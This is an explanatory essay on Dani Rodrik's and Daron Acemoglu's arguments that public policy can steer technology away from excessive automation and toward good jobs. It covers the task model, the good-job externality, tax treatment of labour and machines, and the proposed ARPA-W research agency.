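# Dani Rodrik and Daron Acemoglu on steering technology toward good jobs and shared prosperity

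## Two economists and the idea that technology can be steered

The economists Dani Rodrik of Harvard and Daron Acemoglu of MIT argue that a society can influence which kinds of technology it develops, not only how fast it develops them. Both think that markets, left alone, produce too much automation (machines or software taking over tasks that people did before) and too few good jobs. They came to this view from different fields and through different arguments.

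Rodrik works on globalization and industrial policy, which is government action to change what an economy produces, and how, for a public goal. His more recent work asks how an economy could produce more jobs that support a middle-class life. Acemoglu has written a lot about political institutions, most famously in *Why Nations Fail*, with James Robinson. Since the late 1990s he has also built models of "directed technological change", in which the direction of innovation, meaning which kinds of invention people pursue, depends on what is profitable. He has also studied automation with the economist Pascual Restrepo.

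### Why economists took technology as given

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, output depends on capital, labor and a level of technology that rises for reasons outside the model. John Hicks had already suggested in 1932 that expensive labor would prompt inventions that save labor. Economists in the 1960s tried to build on Hicks. Acemoglu recounts in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that they relied on ad hoc rules for the direction of technology, and that their results depended on the rules they picked. Their models did not include inventors who choose between projects for profit.

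Economists have long accepted that markets may pay for too little research overall. But according to Acemoglu, they commonly argue that once the government has supported research in general, the market is the best judge of where the effort should go. Governments that tried to pick winners have often failed.

Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) models profit-seeking inventors who can make tools for one group of workers or another. Two incentives affect their choice. The price effect favors tools for the scarcer group, because the goods that group makes sell at a high price. The market size effect favors tools for the larger group, because more people will use them. If firms can easily substitute one group for the other, the market size effect is stronger, and demand for a group may even rise as the group grows. This may explain why new technology favored educated workers more strongly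 from the 1980s, as their numbers were growing. New technology has not always favored skilled workers. The slides for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* give the example of interchangeable parts, which displaced skilled artisans who worked with chisel and file, first in firearms and later in clocks, locks and typewriters.

A theory of this kind predicts which direction the market will take, but leaves open whether that direction is good. Anthony Atkinson, a British economist who studied inequality throughout his career, treated that as a question for governments. Atkinson (2014), in *After Piketty?*, starts from a model by Lawrence Summers in which robots can supplement human labor. A worker does $A$ units of work for a wage $w$, while a unit of robot capital does $B$ units and has to earn a return $r$. Firms use no robots as long as $w/r$ is below $A/B$, and start to use them when wages reach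 that ratio. From then on, growth no longer raises wages relative to the return on capital, and capital's share of income rises.

Much therefore depends on $A/B$, and Atkinson argued that this ratio results from decisions. Whoever invested in raising $B$ could have spent the money on raising $A$, the productivity of workers. He expected the owners of capital, if they decide alone, to prefer robots, partly to avoid industrial conflict later. A government has wider concerns. Atkinson's example was meals on wheels. A drone could bring food to a housebound person, but not the human contact that is an essential part of the service for many old people.

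A year later Atkinson made the idea the first proposal in his book *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* He wrote that "the direction of technological change should be an explicit concern of policy-makers" and called for innovation that makes workers more employable (*The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality – What can be done?'*). In a May 2015 lecture, he said that society should choose the social over the economic good in matters of technology, according to the RSA's *Inequality and technology* (2015). That wording seems to imply that steering technology may reduce output. Acemoglu and Rodrik make the bolder claim that the market's own choice of technology is wasteful even by the ordinary standard of efficiency.

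Both economists also think that factors other than profit shape the direction of technology. Acemoglu points to the norms of researchers, many of whom most covet software that matches human performance, and so work more on replacing people than on helping them. He admits that this is hard to test, since an outsider cannot easily tell a fad from a promising field. In his column *Technology for all* (2020), carried by The Jordan Times, Rodrik describes innovation as "shaped by moral frames, incentives, and power". As an example of power, he cites physicians who keep less-credentialed medical workers from doing advanced tasks, which limits the use of technologies that would let nurses do more. He also recalls the driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran in the 2000s to reduce battlefield casualties, which helped create the research community behind today's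 autonomous cars. The contests are decent evidence that public money can change the direction of technology, but they don't show that an agency concerned with jobs would choose well.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of such tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the first result is displacement, in which the money that used to pay a worker goes to the machine's owner. But the firm automated because the machine was cheaper, so prices fall, and buyers can afford more of everything, including the things people still make. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is.

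Innovation can also create new tasks that need human skill. In a March 2019 column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu and Restrepo use the mechanization of American farming as an example. Mechanization displaced a huge share of the workforce and lowered labor's share of value added. At the same time, growing industries needed people for new tasks, many of them clerical, and wages and employment grew. John Maynard Keynes had predicted "technological unemployment" around 1930. In *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that Keynes was right about the pace of automation but did not anticipate the new tasks.

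In the simplest case, buyers spend an equal share of their money on each task, whatever its price. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, then equals the share of tasks that people do.

Take an economy that spends 100 dollars, one dollar on each of 100 tasks. People do 60 of them and earn 60 dollars. Machines do the other 40. Now machines take over ten of the human tasks. Workers earn 50 dollars, and the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent. This happens whether the machines are superb or barely worth installing. The quality of the machines shows up in prices:

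- If the machines do the ten tasks 5 percent more cheaply than people did, a tenth of all spending goes 5 percent further. The price level falls by about 0.5 percent ($0.95^{0.1} \approx 0.995$), and the workers' 50 dollars buy what 50.3 dollars bought before.
- If the machines cost half as much as people did, the price level falls by about 6.7 percent ($0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.933$), and real labor income is about 53.6 dollars.

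Workers are worse off in both cases. Lower prices alone would bring them back to 60 only if the machines did the ten tasks for about 16 percent of what people cost.

The machine that saves 5 percent is an example of so-so automation, which displaces workers but saves so little that productivity hardly rises. In the example, real output rises by half a percent, and workers lose about a sixth of their income. Perhaps the least intuitive result of the model is that, if a machine is going to replace workers, they are better off when it saves a lot.

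If ten new tasks that only people can do then replace ten of the machines' tasks, people again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and the labor share returns to 60 percent. If the new tasks were instead added to the original hundred, people would do 60 of 110, and the share would recover only to about 55 percent.

The example holds total spending at 100 dollars and hourly pay constant, so workers lose hours of paid work. In a real economy, wages would change too, and cheaper production could attract investment and raise total spending. If it did, workers would get back more than they do in the example.

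A lower labor share does not by itself make automation a mistake. It changes who gets the income, and an economist who cares only about efficiency could accept that. Automation is a market failure only if what the firm saves differs from what society saves. Acemoglu finds such a gap in the labor market, where imperfections can hold the wage above the social cost of labor. Suppose a job pays 25 dollars an hour, and the worker's time would be worth 20 dollars in its next best use. A machine that does the job for 22 dollars an hour saves the firm 3 dollars but leaves society 2 dollars worse off. Inventors sell to firms, so they develop what saves firms money, and too much research goes into such machines.

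The Project Syndicate column adds that the further automation pulls ahead of other approaches, the more the market rewards investment in it. It also says that governments widen this lead by taxing labor while subsidizing equipment. By 2019, Acemoglu was arguing for reasons like these that automation had become excessive. He proposes what he calls an intermediate position, in which private firms do the experimenting and the government corrects distortions it can measure, without needing to know which invention will succeed.

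### Rodrik's route: the jobs that employers do not offer

Rodrik developed his version with Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School, and it starts with employers rather than inventors. In *Building a Good Jobs Economy*, Rodrik and Sabel (2019) admit that the definition of a good job is "necessarily slippery". They mean stable, formal employment with core labor protections, a clear career path, and enough pay for some saving and a middle-class life by regional standards. Rodrik (2022), in *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, gives a shorter list: a middle-class living standard, adequate benefits, reasonable autonomy, economic security and a career ladder. He adds that high enough productivity is essential, since bargaining only divides the surplus a firm already produces.

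A firm considers the price of labor, but not what happens to the town when the work goes. A good job benefits the community, and nobody pays the employer for that benefit, which Rodrik calls a good-job externality. Firms therefore create too few good jobs, just as they pollute too much when other people bear part of the harm.

Rodrik and Sabel draw their evidence mostly from places that lost jobs. The sociologist William Julius Wilson traced broken families, drug abuse and crime in American inner cities to the disappearance of blue-collar jobs. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American communities with different levels of exposure to Chinese imports. In the hardest-hit communities, more young men were neither working nor studying, more men died of drug and alcohol abuse and homicide, and more children lived in poverty. Voters in exposed districts also became less likely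 to elect moderates. Research on Sweden found a similar political pattern after cuts to social insurance and taxes widened the income gap between people with steady jobs and everyone else.

Rodrik and Sabel cite only one estimate of the externality's size. Benjamin Austin and colleagues put the cost to others of a person not working at 0.21 to 0.36 times the wage of a low-income worker, or roughly 6,300 to 10,800 dollars a year for someone who would earn 30,000 dollars. Rodrik and Sabel believe that the social and political costs are much higher, but they give no figure. The Austin estimate compares work with no work, and the import studies follow communities where jobs vanished. Neither isolates the harm done when an insecure warehouse job replaces a secure factory job, which is what evidence for a *good-job* externality would have to measure.

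Rodrik and Sabel expect most firms to add good jobs only when a public agency offers something in return. The management scholar Zeynep Ton argues that companies can raise profits by treating their workers better. If she is right, there is little externality to correct. Rodrik and Sabel grant that such opportunities exist, but cite a review by Paul Osterman that found limited evidence for them.

The textbook answer to a positive externality is a subsidy equal to its value, in this case a payment for employment. Rodrik and Sabel think this falls short, because the government would need to know how large the benefit is, and what counts as a good job varies by place and over time. They propose that agencies and firms set provisional targets together and revise them as they learn. Agencies would help existing firms become more productive, support new and expanding ones, and train workers for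 the jobs that result. They model this method on ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, whose staff review projects every quarter and add or delete milestones in 45 percent of them. Research projects differ from jobs programs, and Rodrik and Sabel acknowledge that the fit is imperfect. Rodrik later applied the method to technology itself by proposing a federal agency called ARPA-W.

### Two different market failures

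The failure Acemoglu describes concerns which technologies inventors build, while the one Rodrik and Sabel describe concerns which jobs employers offer with the technologies they have. Fixing one would not necessarily fix the other. Software that let nurses carry out procedures that now require a doctor would be a success in Acemoglu's terms, but a hospital could still staff the work with temporary contracts and no prospect of promotion. Conversely, a hospital might be glad to offer its nurses careers but find that every vendor sells tools for employing fewer of them.

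The failures feed each other through wages. Rodrik and Sabel note that when wages rise, firms look for technologies that replace workers, so a country that simply mandates better jobs may get fewer of them. Acemoglu makes a similar argument about the decades after the Second World War, when minimum wages and collective bargaining helped spread prosperity in the industrialized countries. He argues that these institutions worked because new tasks were also making workers more productive, and that without those tasks they would have given firms another reason to automate.

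## The 2019 network and the Peterson Institute conference on inequality

In February 2019, Rodrik, Suresh Naidu of Columbia and Gabriel Zucman of Berkeley introduced Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP), a network of academic economists who write research-based policy briefs. They explained its purpose in a Boston Review essay, *Economics After Neoliberalism*. They use "inclusive" to mean that economists should look at how everyone fares, not just the average person, and should count health, the climate and political rights as well as income.

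The idea came partly from a workshop on "new thinking beyond neoliberalism" that the three had attended in early 2018 with historians, lawyers, sociologists and political scientists. The participants agreed that decades of deregulation, tax cuts and weaker labor protections had failed society. But many people blame economics for those policies, and the three economists found themselves on the defensive.

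### Does mainstream economics favor free markets?

Naidu and colleagues reply that market fundamentalism, the belief that markets should decide nearly everything, is a "primitive, simplistic perversion" of modern economics. The model in which free markets are maximally efficient dominates only introductory courses, and more advanced students spend much of their time studying how markets fail. Economists have also relied more on data since the 1990s, and some of their findings weakened the case for free-market policies. For example, they found that trade badly damaged some local communities and that financial liberalization produced crises rather than faster growth.

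The three criticize their profession for what they call first-best reasoning, in which an economist finds the ideal policy for a narrow problem and leaves the side effects to others. One of their examples is the growth economist who studies how to promote innovation without worrying about the labor market. Acemoglu and Rodrik both try to consider the two together.

According to Naidu and colleagues, the answer to almost any question in economics is "it depends". They quote Carlos Diaz-Alejandro, who wrote in 1975 that a bright graduate student could choose assumptions to support just about any policy. If theory can support anything, it supports EfIP's proposals no better than it supports laissez-faire, and the choice between them has to rest on evidence. The three accept this, but they are sometimes careless with evidence. They list as a finding that minimum wages do not reduce employment,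 without saying how high a minimum they mean. Later in the essay they grant that few people would rely on a minimum wage above a certain level.

Much of the essay is about power, which many economists leave out because they think nobody can study it rigorously. Employers often face little competition for their workers, a situation known as monopsony. They can then hold wages down because underpaid workers can't easily move to another employer, as they could in a perfectly competitive market. Under monopsony, unions can raise pay without eliminating many jobs, and so can wage boards, which set minimum pay for each industry and occupation. Naidu and colleagues believe there are many such "free lunches", policies that would make the economy fairer without making it poorer. They also suggest that the public might keep part ownership of new technologies, since inventors rely on public research,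 schools and courts.

EfIP also heard from critics. At a session that Rodrik chaired in January 2020, listed in the American Economic Association's *Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP)* (2020), Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago argued that economists too often slip their own preferences into their policy advice. In *Economics after Neoliberalism* (2020), a revised version of the founding essay, Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman admit to a tension between wanting economists to play a part in progressive politics and being reluctant to commit themselves to explicit values. They advise economists to be more open about the values behind their work. This openness matters a good deal for technology, because one can argue for steering it on grounds of efficiency or of fairness.

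### Technology and trade in the first briefs

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia wrote the brief on technology, *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and argues mainly from fairness. He says that an invention lets the economy produce more, but also moves income from some people to others by changing wages and prices. If an AI system replaces radiologists, for example, patients get better diagnoses, radiologists earn less, and nurses and other specialists who depend on scans may earn more. Since total output rises, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. In practice, the government would have to find out who gained how much, and then tax nurses to pay higher-earning radiologists.

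Economists usually ignore such losses, which they call pecuniary externalities. The harm from a factory polluting a river is a net loss to society, but when a machine lowers radiologists' wages, somebody else gains what they lose, so the change in wages does not by itself make the economy less efficient. Korinek answers that a society should take these losses into account if it cares about equality and cannot achieve it through taxes and transfers alone. Someone who cares only about efficiency could reject this and still accept Acemoglu's view that excessive automation wastes resources. In their summary of the brief, Naidu and colleagues also mention an argument closer to Acemoglu's, that innovators may overestimate the social cost of labor and so invest too much in replacing it.

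Korinek cites the fall in labor's share of US income from 66 to 58 percent since the Second World War as evidence that technology has left workers behind. The decline looks much steeper when he counts the extra pay of college graduates as a return on capital, the money invested in their education. On this measure, the share of "raw" labor fell from 57 percent in 1967 to less than 40 percent in 2017, while the graduates' premium rose from 5.6 to 18.2 percent. This is less alarming than it looks, because most of what raw labor lost went to graduates, who are workers too, and their premium would have taken a larger share of income just because there were more of them.

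Korinek would start with government-funded research. The government could fund "intelligence assistance", AI systems that help workers with few skills do jobs they previously couldn't. A private company that develops such a system will probably keep most of the gains, whereas a government could give the system away. He would also consider taxing or subsidizing particular kinds of innovation, or changing the length of their patents. He hopes that inventors who understand the effects on workers will make different choices.

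All this requires some ability to predict how an invention will affect workers. As a rule of thumb, Korinek suggests that a process that cuts costs by automating labor is more likely to hurt workers than a new product that meets a new need. Where officials cannot tell, he would subsidize the employment of low-skilled workers, so that inventors have less reason to look for ways to replace them. He also doubts that public agencies can do everything, noting that Steve Jobs was probably better at designing iPhones than DARPA would have been.

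In his own brief, on trade, Rodrik proposed "social safeguards", which would let a country restrict imports if it showed that its public broadly supported the restriction as a way to protect the domestic social contract. Naidu and colleagues call the proposal distinctive because Rodrik justifies it on social grounds rather than as a remedy for a market failure. That same year, Rodrik and Sabel made an economic argument for intervention, based on the good-job externality, and called the shortage of good jobs a case of "gross economic inefficiency". Rodrik's social-contract argument does not require an estimate of the externality's size.

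### Acemoglu's part in the network

Naidu and colleagues do not name Acemoglu when they describe the first briefs. In the 2020 version, they say that he, Korinek and Max Kasy wrote briefs on how policy, incentives and values shape technology. EfIP held a second session, on labor and technology, at the January 2020 meeting, where Korinek presented his brief and David Autor was a discussant. The American Economic Association does not list Acemoglu on either program. He seems to have contributed to the network without helping to run it.

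In *What role will technology play in the creation of high-paying jobs?*, a World Economic Forum column from April 2019, Acemoglu writes that no known society has created shared prosperity purely through redistribution, and that good jobs give people purpose in a way that transfers do not. He argues that innovation must raise the demand for workers to create such jobs, which also require institutions that protect workers, generous funding for education and an effective safety net.

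Rodrik and Sabel are at least as skeptical of redistribution, which in their view accepts how the economy produces things and "merely ameliorates the results through handouts". They make the same criticism of universal basic income and of education programs that do nothing to ensure that productive jobs will exist. But Rodrik put less weight than Acemoglu on inventing different technology. In his column *The good jobs challenge*, Rodrik (2019) complains that governments are preoccupied with the most advanced technologies and the most productive firms. He wants them to promote jobs that suit the skills people already have.

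The dismissal of redistribution is open to challenge. Acemoglu later wrote that building shared prosperity mainly on redistribution "is a fantasy", which a critic in Boston Review called "a striking declaration". The lack of a historical precedent supports Acemoglu only up to a point, since no past society had machines that could do most of its work. If AI reached that stage, we could infer little from the past about whether redistribution could succeed.

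EfIP has since started a podcast. The host, Ralph Ranalli, opened an episode on good jobs by citing surveys in which as many as 60 percent of working Americans say they do not have a good job, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity.

### The conference, and the case for reversing automation

On October 17 and 18, 2019, Rodrik and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, brought about two dozen policy scholars to the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. According to the institute's description, reproduced by the blogger wwchu (2019) in *Combating Inequality*, the event was meant to take stock of specific policies that could reduce inequality within rich countries. The speakers included the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton and Peter Diamond. Blanchard and Rodrik (2021) edited the conference volume, *Combating Inequality*,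 which MIT Press published. Acemoglu wrote about technology for the volume, as did the growth economist Philippe Aghion and Laura Tyson of Berkeley.

Acemoglu called his chapter "Could We and Should We Reverse (Excessive) Automation?" Two months after the conference, Acemoglu (2019) made the same case in *Automation and Work*, comparing the growth of the US wage bill from 1947 to 1987 with its growth from 1987 to 2017. The wage bill is the total that employers pay their workers, so it shows how strongly the economy demands labor. Acemoglu describes its growth in the later period as "anemic" and says that labor demand has been roughly stagnant since 2000. He and Restrepo attribute this to faster automation and slower creation of new tasks.

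They also hold that automation has hurt productivity, as Axios' *The problem with automation* (April 2019) reported. This is perhaps their most surprising claim, since the usual reason to automate is to produce more with less. If machines had been replacing workers at a large saving, productivity should have grown quickly, but it grew slowly. Acemoglu does not think measurement errors can easily explain this. So-so automation would explain both the weak productivity growth and the weak demand for labor.

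The same totals for the whole economy could also result from a world with little automation, in which trade and the decline of unions held back demand for workers and innovation was slow for other reasons. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence on which industries automated and what happened to the work people did there.

Acemoglu calls automation excessive partly because wages can exceed the social cost of labor and partly because of taxes. According to the IMF's *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021), which sets out his argument, US firms often pay less than 5 percent tax on investments in software and equipment, and some receive a net subsidy. A firm may therefore buy a machine that would not be worth its cost without the tax advantage.

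Acemoglu wants governments to encourage alternatives to automation, not to block technology. His examples include software that adapts lessons to each student and works alongside better-trained teachers, digital tools that let nurses and technicians provide more services, and augmented reality for production-line workers. These products are plausible, but listing them does not show how many jobs they would create or whether they would cost more than the automation they replaced. In *Elizabeth Warren's bold ideas don't go far enough* (2019), Acemoglu also calls for policies to restore workers' bargaining power. He complains that politicians on both the left and the right have lost sight of what drives a modern economy.

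He compares the task to the promotion of green energy, where governments have tried to change the direction of innovation without choosing each invention. Korinek similarly likens a subsidy for low-skilled employment to a price on carbon. The comparison is good evidence that steering is possible, but the energy case was easier in one important respect, because a government can measure the carbon that a power plant emits and tax it by the ton. It has no such measure for automation, and the same software may help nurses do more at one firm and let another firm employ fewer of them.

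### Laura Tyson's more conventional program

Tyson spoke in the same session and took a more optimistic view of history. *Rethinking Inequality Policies* (Tyson 2019), her slides, summarizes what she calls the consensus of economists, that automation raises productivity, which raises incomes, and that people with higher incomes buy more, which creates demand for labor. She sees no historical evidence of a trade-off between productivity and employment, and no evidence of long-term technological unemployment. The losses fall on particular workers and places, and jobs in the middle of the wage distribution are the most exposed.

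Tyson and Acemoglu disagree less about history than they appear to. Her argument begins with a rise in productivity, and he complains that recent automation has raised productivity too little. She also accepts that automation can lower labor's share of income and widen inequality. They differ mainly over what to do. Tyson would mostly help workers adapt and give them more protection, through cheap or free community colleges, more apprenticeships, easier rules for forming unions, and benefits that follow people from job to job.

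She has some ideas for influencing technology itself. She notes that rich countries tax workers much more than capital, which encourages firms to adopt labor-saving technology. She would cut payroll taxes because workers ultimately bear them. But if workers bear the whole tax through lower wages, it does not make them more expensive to employ, so cutting it would raise their take-home pay but do little to discourage automation.

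Tyson would increase federal research spending and shift it away from defense, which received over half, toward economic development and energy, which received less than a tenth. Her main concern in research policy is climate change, and she proposes no research program to develop tools that help workers. But she would expand the centers that help small manufacturers combine new technology with better ways of organizing work, and open them to service firms. Rodrik and Sabel want similar advisory services as part of their good-jobs program.

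Tyson also points to Germany, where works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have a right to take part in decisions about adopting technology. Such a right would change which machines firms buy without requiring officials to judge inventions in advance. Over time it might also influence what vendors develop. It would do less for people outside the firm, whose interests may differ from those of its current employees.

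### Where technology policy fits

In their introduction to the volume, Blanchard and Rodrik sorted policies with a three-by-three grid, which Rodrik went on to use with his Harvard colleague Stefanie Stantcheva. As the Economics Observatory explains, one side of the grid shows whom a policy mainly helps or targets: people at the bottom of the income distribution, the middle class, or those at the very top. The other side shows when it acts:

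- Pre-production policies shape what people bring to the labor market, such as their education.
- Production policies influence what firms decide and how the labor market works.
- Post-production policies redistribute income afterward, for example through transfers.

A more familiar distinction is between redistribution and "pre-distribution", which covers everything that affects incomes before taxes and transfers. Rodrik and Stantcheva find it useful to split pre-distribution in two. The older scheme would group a community college with a program to develop tools for nurses. Their grid separates the two because the college trains workers, while the program changes the jobs on offer.

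Policy on the direction of technology therefore belongs in the production row. Rodrik's version mostly fits the middle-class column, since he wants to increase the supply of middle-class jobs. Korinek's intelligence assistance would fit better in the low-income column, because he designed it for unskilled workers. Taxes are harder to place because a government may tax wages or profits after production to pay for transfers, but Acemoglu and Tyson both argue that the balance of taxes changes which machines firms buy.

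The grid shows where a government could act but not which policies work. The record of job-creation programs is mixed, and Rodrik and Sabel admit that researchers have found few that succeed reliably in different places. They argue that evaluators should judge the method of setting and revising goals rather than each program, since the right program will vary from town to town. That is reasonable, but it makes their proposal hard to refute, because defenders of a failed program can always say that the agency was still learning. A fair test would need to compare many places that used the method with similar places that did not.

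By 2021 Rodrik had added technology to his own policy proposals. In *Fixing Capitalism's Good Jobs Problem*, Rodrik and Stantcheva (2021) argue that education, progressive taxes and social insurance cannot by themselves repair a labor market that is losing its middle-tier jobs. They propose training programs linked to employers, industrial and regional policies aimed at good jobs, and innovation policies that reward labor-friendly technologies, which complement workers with ordinary skills instead of displacing them.

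## Tax reform and a public research agency for workers, 2020 to 2022

By 2020 Acemoglu and Rodrik agreed that the market puts too much effort into replacing workers, but they started with different remedies. Acemoglu looked for the problem in the tax code. In 2022 Rodrik proposed a federal research agency and a network of local partnerships with employers.

### How the tax code treats workers and machines

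Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, compare the effective tax rate on labor with the rate on equipment and software. They use effective rates because many corporations pay less than the statutory rate. The effective rate on a machine is the share of its required return, after depreciation, that goes to taxes. If investors want 4 percent after tax and the machine must earn 5 percent after depreciation to provide it, taxes take one of the five points, and the effective rate is 20 percent.

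How much the corporate tax discourages a firm from buying a machine depends largely on how soon the firm can deduct the cost from its taxable profit. Since 2002 Congress has repeatedly allowed "bonus depreciation", which lets firms deduct a large part of the cost at once instead of spreading it over the machine's life. If a firm deducts the full cost at once, the government in effect pays a share of the price and later takes the same share of the returns, so the tax no longer discourages the purchase. A firm that borrows the money can also deduct the interest, and may end up with a net subsidy.

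Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the effective tax rate on labor by combining the payroll tax of 15.3 percent with an average income tax of about 10 percent. They also adjust for health insurance and pensions, which are exempt from these taxes but which workers value at about 65 cents for each dollar the employer spends. The effective rate is 25.5 percent. It would be 33.5 percent if they counted the public benefits people lose by working.

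The tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. The gap between the tax rates on labor and machines grew from about 5 points to 20. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of machines through 2022, after which the deduction began to shrink. The tax law of July 2025 made the full deduction permanent, so the gap is probably still close to its 2018 level.

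### What a different tax code might do

Economists usually advise governments to set lower taxes on whatever responds more strongly to taxation. From earlier estimates, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the supplies of labor and capital respond about equally, which would justify similar rates. But they also estimate that wages exceed the value of workers' time by about 15 percent, so firms hire too few people even without taxes. To offset this, they would tax labor at 18 percent and capital at 27 percent. In their model, switching to these rates from the tax system of the 2010s raises employment by 4 percent and labor's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare rises by much less, the equivalent of 0.4 percent more consumption, partly because people who take the extra jobs give up time they valued.

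If Congress would not go that far, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an automation tax of about 10 percent on machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. A firm would then replace workers only if doing so cut the cost of the task by more than 10 percent. Employment would rise by 1.1 percent, and output would fall by 0.1 percent.

Output hardly changes because the tax stops only automation that is barely profitable. Taxes on labor also widen the gap between what a firm gains by replacing a worker and what society gains. By the study's estimates, a worker who costs an employer 30 dollars an hour gives up time worth only about 19 dollars, and taxes account for about 7.65 dollars of the difference. Machines are also taxed, but much less.

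An automation tax differs from a tax on all robots. Where machines are far better than people, cheaper machines help workers by raising demand for the tasks people still do. Acemoglu and colleagues would therefore combine the automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital in general.

They also asked what else the government could have achieved with the revenue it gave up by cutting taxes on equipment and software between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Each reform in the table costs the same in total.

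| Reform, starting from the tax system of 2000 | Change in employment | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| The actual cuts in capital taxes | +1.0% | $163,000 |
| Slightly larger cuts in capital taxes, with an automation tax | +2.4% | $67,000 |
| A cut in labor taxes | +3.6% | $46,000 |
| Higher capital taxes and much lower labor taxes | +5.1% | $32,000 |

These results come from a model, and when the three presented the study at Brookings, Blanchard was disappointed not to see more direct evidence that taxes affect automation. Eric Zwick, who commented on the study, cited some evidence on bonus depreciation. Firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break also paid more in total wages, and employment in the areas most affected rose or stayed the same. This does not contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model also predicts a small rise in employment when capital gets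 cheaper. One of the studies Zwick cited fits their argument better, because it found that firms that responded to the incentive hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

The estimates depend heavily on how the supply of capital responds to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume it rises by 0.65 percent when investors keep 1 percent more of their returns. Zwick pointed to estimates between 6 and 14 percent. Robert Hall of Stanford argued that if the response is unlimited, as many economists have assumed, the best tax on capital is about 10 percent, which is what firms were paying in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that a single firm's investment may respond strongly, but the total supply of capital depends on savers, who respond much less. He admitted the evidence is noisy. Zwick was more confident in the direction of the result than in its size, which seems fair.

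The automation tax drew more criticism. Lawrence Katz of Harvard pointed out that tax officials can tell a building from a computer program, but can't tell whether a program helps workers or replaces them. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases, since consultants already help companies classify parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment to qualify for bonus depreciation. Katz also cited French research in which automation increased employment in industries that face foreign competition. A tax on modest improvements could reduce employment in those industries, because firms might lose business to competitors abroad.

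Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of the tax needed more thought. He turned instead to reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes, which would make a separate automation tax less necessary or even unnecessary. He told Brookings that he liked this approach because "you are leaving automation decisions in the private sector" (quoted in the summary of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*).

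But even ideal taxes might leave inventors working on the wrong things. In an extension of the model, companies that develop technology capture only part of its value, and changing direction costs them more than continuing. If past policy has already led them to concentrate on automation, correcting the tax rates will not fully reverse that. Acemoglu had found the same problem in climate policy, where a carbon tax alone does too little if dirty technology is already more advanced. He and his coauthors conclude that the government may need to subsidize the creation of new tasks for workers, but they do not say how it would choose what to fund.

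### ARPA-W

Rodrik and Stantcheva had already called for innovation policies that favor labor-friendly technology, and in 2022 Rodrik proposed an agency for this purpose in a paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy program at Brookings. He cites Atkinson and Acemoglu for the claim that society can influence the direction of technology, and lists the tax bias as one of several influences on it. Another is venture capital, which favors inventions that pay off quickly for investors and may neglect those whose benefits go to society at large.

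Rodrik's examples of what the agency might fund come from Acemoglu and Restrepo: the tools for teachers and nurses, and augmented reality for factory workers. He adds a comparison of car factories. In 2016 Elon Musk planned to have robots do everything in the plant that built Tesla's Model 3. The plan failed, and Musk conceded that he had automated too much. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had workers and lightweight robots share the assembly line, which made it easier to customize cars. Robots have improved a good deal since then, so the comparison is better evidence that manufacturers have a choice than that using workers will always be the better option.

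ARPA-W would copy the management model of DARPA, the defense research agency. Program directors come from universities, industry or elsewhere in government for terms of three to five years. They set goals with scientists and companies, then agree on milestones with each funded team. As at ARPA-E, the two sides can revise the milestones during the research.

Every quarter the team reports its progress, and the agency rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed a milestone but should recover, and red if it has missed a critical milestone and may fail. A red rating brings more site visits, calls and written analysis. If the project does not recover, the director sends an "at risk" letter, usually one or two quarters before ending it. The agency can also increase the budget of a project that is doing unusually well.

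Rodrik offers a first checklist for deciding what counts as labor-friendly. The agency would give priority to technologies that

- complement what workers with mid-level skills can do,
- expand the range of tasks they can perform,
- help them tailor services to different customers, and
- increase labor's share of the value that a firm produces.

The last test comes from Acemoglu, who suggested in 2021 that governments could use the labor share to distinguish automation from the creation of new tasks. This test is hard for an agency to use because it has to choose projects before anyone has used the technology. A firm's labor share may also move for other reasons, such as a change in prices or in its workers' bargaining power. The other three tests are easier to apply early on, because a trial can show whether a nurse is able to do something new.

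DARPA also has the advantage of working for a military that knows roughly what it wants and can buy the results. ARPA-W would instead have to persuade hospitals, schools and factories to use its inventions as intended. Rodrik proposes incubators, demonstration projects and advisory services to help with this. He also wants these programs to report what happens to jobs, so that the agency can improve its definition of labor-friendly technology.

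### Can officials know enough to steer?

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organization, argues that officials cannot spot so-so automation in advance. It first cites Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, who in 1964 still called it "a solution seeking a problem". An official would have to predict whether people will work with a tool or lose their tasks to it, how much it will raise productivity, whether other firms in the supply chain will hire more people, and which later inventions will build on it. The group acknowledges that public money helped create the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but notes that the people who award research grants do not have to forecast the demand for labor.

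Rodrik assumes that officials are ignorant too, so he wants them to revise their goals often. He thinks an agency doesn't need to pick winners so long as it can "let losers fail". He expects many projects to fail and would judge the agency by its whole portfolio, as a venture capitalist would. The US Department of Energy guaranteed 535 million dollars in loans to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. The department also lent Tesla 465 million dollars, which Tesla repaid early.

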